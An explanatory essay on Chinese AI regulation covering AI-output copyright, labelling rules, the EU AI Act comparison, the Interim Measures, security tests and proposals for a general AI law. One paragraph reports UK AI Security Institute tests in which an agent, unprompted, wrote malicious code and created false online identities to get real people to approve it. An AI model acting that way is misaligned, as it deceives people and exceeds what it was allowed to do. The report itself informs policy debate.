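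Ding would break copyright into separate rules and ask what each is for. The right to license copies can help a company recover an investment, and the right to put a name on a work can help it build a reputation. The right to prevent distortion of a work protects an author's personal connection to it, a connection that a company producing millions of posters hardly has. A court or legislature could therefore grant some of these rights and withhold others.

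The Beijing Internet Court has kept closer to the traditional approach. One of the cases in its *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) concerned a user named Li, who made a portrait of a young woman with the image model Stable Diffusion in February 2023. Li chose the model, wrote prompts for what the picture should and should not contain, and adjusted the settings. Another person cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an online article. The court held that Li's choices reflected intellectual effort and personal judgment, and protected the picture as a work of art.

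The court thus identified the user as the human author, while Ding would start with the company. The court's approach seems more natural for a picture that took many rounds of adjustment, because the company did not know what Li wanted, but it is less convincing for a poster made from a single sentence. The 2026 Opinions leave open whether AI-generated content can be a copyright work, so neither approach has prevailed.

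### Signatures and labels

Ding would give AI companies the initial right of signature, meaning the right to have their name on the output, as a reputational incentive. A company known for reliable translations would have a reason to sign them and to keep them reliable. "Initial" suggests the company could transfer the right, for example to the tea shop through the service agreement. The Beijing case was partly about this right, and Ding's default would have favoured the company behind Stable Diffusion over Li.

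Ding would use public law to require a company to sign outputs that pose a high risk to the public. The company could then no longer sign only the work that made it look good.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, overlap with Ding's compulsory signature, which would cover only high-risk outputs. The rules serve a somewhat different purpose and apply to AI-generated content much more generally. They require visible or audible labels telling people that AI generated the content, and hidden metadata labels that include the provider's name or code. The hidden label is the closest equivalent to a signature, but few people look at metadata, and a screenshot can remove it.

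A video of a supposed fire at an industrial park in Zhejiang spread widely before the authorities identified it as an AI-generated rumour, according to People's Daily Online. A visible label could have warned viewers that the fire was not real. The signature Ding proposes would also have named the company whose system generated the video, giving that company a reason to refuse similar requests. But it would not have identified the person who made the video, and some viewers might have trusted the video more because it carried a familiar company's name.

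## How strictly to regulate large models

Ding's compulsory signature would apply only to outputs that pose a high risk to the public. In the 2024 article on AI risk, Ding argues for the same selective approach to regulation in general, mainly by criticising the EU's AI Act. Ding also published a full Chinese translation of the Act, *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文* (2024).

### The case against the EU's model

The AI Act divides uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, including those that employers use to sort job applications. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, it mainly requires that users be told they are dealing with a machine. It leaves other uses largely unregulated. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. If training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes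 that the model poses a systemic risk, and its provider must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Ding thinks this classification is partly reasonable but criticizes it on three points. The abstract states them very briefly, so the examples here are only illustrations.

The first is that the Act combines the risk that a product injures someone with the risk that a system violates fundamental rights, and the two do not fit together well. A manufacturer can test a machine before selling it and estimate how often it will hurt people. A risk to rights depends much more on who uses the system and on whom. Face-matching software may have the same error rate when it unlocks a phone as when police use it to scan a demonstration, but the consequences for people's rights are very different.

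Ding also considers the four levels unscientific and rigid. Suppose two companies buy the same program for ranking job applications. One lets it choose 20 people out of 5,000 with no human check. The other has 30 applicants, and a manager reads every application anyway. Both uses would probably be high-risk under the Act. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, so it is less rigid than the four levels suggest, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

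Ding finds the special treatment of generative AI and large models unreasonable, probably because a general model has no single use to assess. The same model can write a bedtime story and recommend a dose of medicine, and regulators can tell little about either use from the amount of computing that went into the model.

Ding traces all three problems to the EU's wish to regulate AI risk uniformly, and concludes that China should supervise AI by industry, sector and existing legal relationship rather than simply copy the EU's approach. The health authorities would then presumably deal with diagnostic software and the financial regulator with automated lending, each using the law it already applies to doctors or banks.

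Ding distinguishes risks to national security and major public safety, which the state may regulate in advance, from most commercial risks, which can wait for tort law. This is the closest Ding comes to listing which risks need rules now and which can wait.

Ding also wants the law to treat public authorities differently from companies. A customer who distrusts a shop's chatbot can go to another shop, but someone wrongly denied a benefit by a government system has nowhere else to apply. Ding recommends tort law only for companies, which suggests stricter advance rules for public bodies.

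Ding objects to uniform regulation, but that is not an argument for delaying a general AI law, because a single statute could still contain different rules for hospitals, banks and courts.

### Where the Interim Measures moved the same way

The final Interim Measures regulate more lightly and with more differentiation than the April draft in several places. Ding's article appeared a year later, so it cannot have caused these changes. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, attribute them to public comments on the draft in general.

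Article 2 of the draft applied to those who "research, develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. Han Kun's comparison of the two texts (2023) shows that the drafters deleted the reference to research and development and expressly excluded organisations that do not offer a service to the mainland public. Duan, Cai and Jin think this greatly reduces the compliance burden while a model is in development, and reassures companies that want to use generative AI for internal work. The change also fits Ding's preference for regulating applications. A laboratory can train a very powerful model without any duty under the Measures until it offers the model to the public, although the statutes on data and personal information still apply.

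Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and provides for graded supervision, which resembles scenario-based regulation but is much vaguer. Sorting services into levels could easily produce something like the EU's four tiers, which Ding considers too rigid. The result will depend largely on the graded rules that Article 16 leaves to the individual agencies.

The change to penalties in Article 21 was smaller than it looks. The draft would have allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and let regulators end a service permanently. PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, notes that the final text removed both. Where no statute provides a penalty, the authorities now start with a warning or an order to correct the problem and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. A fine of 100,000 yuan would have been trivial for a large company, but a month's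 suspension could be very expensive. Fines under the statutes behind the Measures also still apply, and under the Personal Information Protection Law they can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

Other changes had mixed effects. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, note that the drafters dropped a clause requiring providers to check users' real names. But the drafters also added health to the forms of discrimination that providers must prevent, and they kept the ban on politically prohibited content.

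Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a sharp turn from a draft heavy on control to a text that took more account of innovation. This is fair for the rules on research and the softer duties on accuracy and data quality, but less convincing for the checks that a public chatbot has to pass.

### Security assessment and algorithm filing

The draft required every provider to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering a service to the public. Article 17 of the final text limits both duties to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". That description would fairly clearly cover a general chatbot that answers questions about politics but would hardly cover a tool that removes background noise from recordings, so the limit helps specialised services much more than it helps the companies behind the best-known models.

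The algorithm filing mostly requires disclosure. Under the recommendation-algorithm provisions, a provider has ten working days from the start of its service to submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. If the documents are complete, the regulator registers the algorithm and publishes a filing number. The provider must update the entry when the details change.

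The security assessment looks at what the model actually does. TC260-003, the 2024 requirements that also set the 5% limit on harmful training data, describes the tests:

- The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the listed risks, and draws at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- From a second bank, the provider draws questions that the model ought to refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
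- A third bank contains questions that the model ought to answer, including ones about Chinese history, culture and the political system. It may refuse no more than 5%.

The third test prevents a provider from passing the others with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The thresholds also allow some errors, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in a test of 1,000 questions and still pass.

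Jia and Wang noticed that the final text, unlike the draft, no longer explicitly requires providers to complete the two procedures before serving the public. Practice seems to have been stricter than the text. In late August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect, eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their large models to the Chinese public. Asian Legal Business described these as the first models "approved for registration" under the Measures. If a company has to wait for approval, registration works much like a licence.

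Ding's approach would justify only part of this system. Questions about terrorism or subversion fall within national security, where Ding accepts direct regulation of models. But TC260-003 also covers discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of other people's rights, and Ding would presumably leave most of those to the law on the particular use, and to the courts if someone suffered harm. Still, once a provider has to run 1,000 test questions anyway, adding some about discrimination takes little extra work, and it may prevent small harms that nobody would sue over.

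### Can the law wait for harm?

The main danger of light regulation is that rules may come too late to prevent the first serious accident. Angela Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that China's leniency may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over European and American competitors. But she warns that regulation could fall behind the technology, leading to accidents and even disasters.

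Zhang is criticising Chinese policy, but the argument also applies to Ding's reliance on tort law. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company with assets of 50 million yuan releases a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing 5 billion yuan of damage. The expected damage is 5 million yuan, but the company can lose at most 50 million, so its own expected loss is only 50,000. A precaution that cost 1 million yuan and removed the danger would be well worth it for society, but the company would save money by skipping it.

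Ding's framework lets the state regulate major threats to public safety in advance, but it is hard to know which models pose such a threat. A hospital regulator can judge how a hospital uses a model, but probably can't tell whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid. To find out, someone has to test the model itself before its release. The public-safety exception may therefore need to be quite broad, and Ding's approach may increasingly resemble the EU's rules for general-purpose models as models become more capable.

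The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions while it was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and created false online identities to persuade real people to approve it. According to the institute, nobody had prompted the deception. Rules based on a model's intended use would not have helped much, because the agent was not intended to deceive people.

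Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, proposed in September 2026 that the law should identify risks by capability as well as by scenario. Li also proposed rules on the identity of AI agents, what they may do without permission, and how people record and control their actions. This seems a sensible addition to Ding's approach, because an agent that can write code and contact strangers needs some controls whether its owner is a bank or a travel agency.

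He Bo, who directs internet law research at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, discussed the British incident with Time Weekly (2026) in *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发* and described AI as reaching the critical point of the "Collingridge dilemma". The dilemma is that early on, nobody can predict a technology's effects well enough to regulate it, but once the effects are clear, the technology is too widespread to control easily. He Bo nonetheless thought China already had a basic legal framework and mainly needed to enforce it. That is reassuring only if the existing rules cover the dangerous cases, and the Interim Measures do not cover models that their developers have not offered to the public.

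Other writers are more worried about regulating too early. *中國人工智能立法*, a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation treat different risks as if they would all arrive at once. It recommends considering differences in stage of development, capability and setting. This position is close to Ding's but gives capability a larger role.

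Ding's published abstracts do not address these objections directly. The January 2025 tort article partly answers them by counting exposing people to risk among the wrongs that tort law should deal with. A court that accepted this might act before an accident occurred, but only if somebody knew about the danger and brought a case.

### One AI law or many rules

Supporters of light regulation disagree about whether China needs a general AI law, which is a separate question from how strict the rules should be.

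When the Beihang University law journal published the symposium *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), its editors wrote that the mainstream view among scholars now favoured faster AI legislation, although scholars still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. Several complete drafts already existed, including one that a group of scholars released in March 2024, available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024).

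The scholars' draft is a single national statute that begins with general provisions. Zhang Linghan (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, defends a law of this type, which would promote development, set out general principles and institutions, and let legislators improve the details gradually. Zhang Linghan and Ding both want to avoid rigid rules, but Zhang Linghan thinks a general law can do this, while Ding puts more trust in the existing law of each sector.

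Zhou Hanhua (2024), in *论我国人工智能立法的定位*, is more cautious. Zhou recommends small, flexible steps because a one-size-fits-all law could do damage that is hard to reverse. Zhou also wants government departments to repeal existing rules that obstruct AI. Regulation can be heavy even without a general law, since a company may face a dozen separate rules instead.

Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, uses the same problem to argue for a dedicated law. Wang says China's scattered provisions leave gaps in some areas and cause duplicate supervision in others. A group at Zhejiang University released its own draft AI law in October 2026. Scholars told Caixin (2026), in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*, that the draft responds to complaints from companies about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small companies. If one set of tests could satisfy several regulators, a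 general law might reduce the regulatory burden.

A compromise would combine a general part with rules for particular settings. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) recommend this structure in *人工智能立法*, with clear safety limits and regulation that varies by scenario. They are more willing than Ding to borrow from the EU, but Ding could probably accept much of their proposal if the general part did not impose the same duties on every large model.

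The government has been moving slowly towards a statute. The State Council's 2024 plan again listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, as Geopolitechs (2024) reported. In its May 2026 plan, the State Council instead called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. In its own plan, published the same day, the Standing Committee asked the responsible bodies to research and draft such legislation, with deliberation to follow "as circumstances permit", according to Legal Daily. The plan set no date for a vote.

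On 31 July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission said that China would speed up the AI Law (ITHome, 2026). Beijing News (2026) reported on 2 November that Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice had also called for progress on AI legislation. Meanwhile, cities and provinces have been writing their own rules. *AI立法地方探路*, in the magazine Outlook (2026), describes this as a way to explore what national safety rules should contain.

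Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defended a slow approach to legislation in a July interview with Legal Daily. Zhi said that industries use AI too differently for a broad law to be precise, and that a premature one might consist of empty principles. In Zhi's view, local rules and court decisions can provide experience first, and legislators should wait to pass a general law until they understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the current rules work in practice.

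The drawback of this argument grows with time, because legislators who wait until they fully understand the technology may wait indefinitely. By November 2026, the Interim Measures had been in force for more than three years, and AI agents could do things that the drafters of the Measures had hardly considered in 2023. Zhi does want some legislation sooner, and proposes moving algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law within three to five years. That would make both procedures more authoritative and easier to enforce, but also harder to change, so Ding's question of which models and uses need checking in advance would matter more than it does now.
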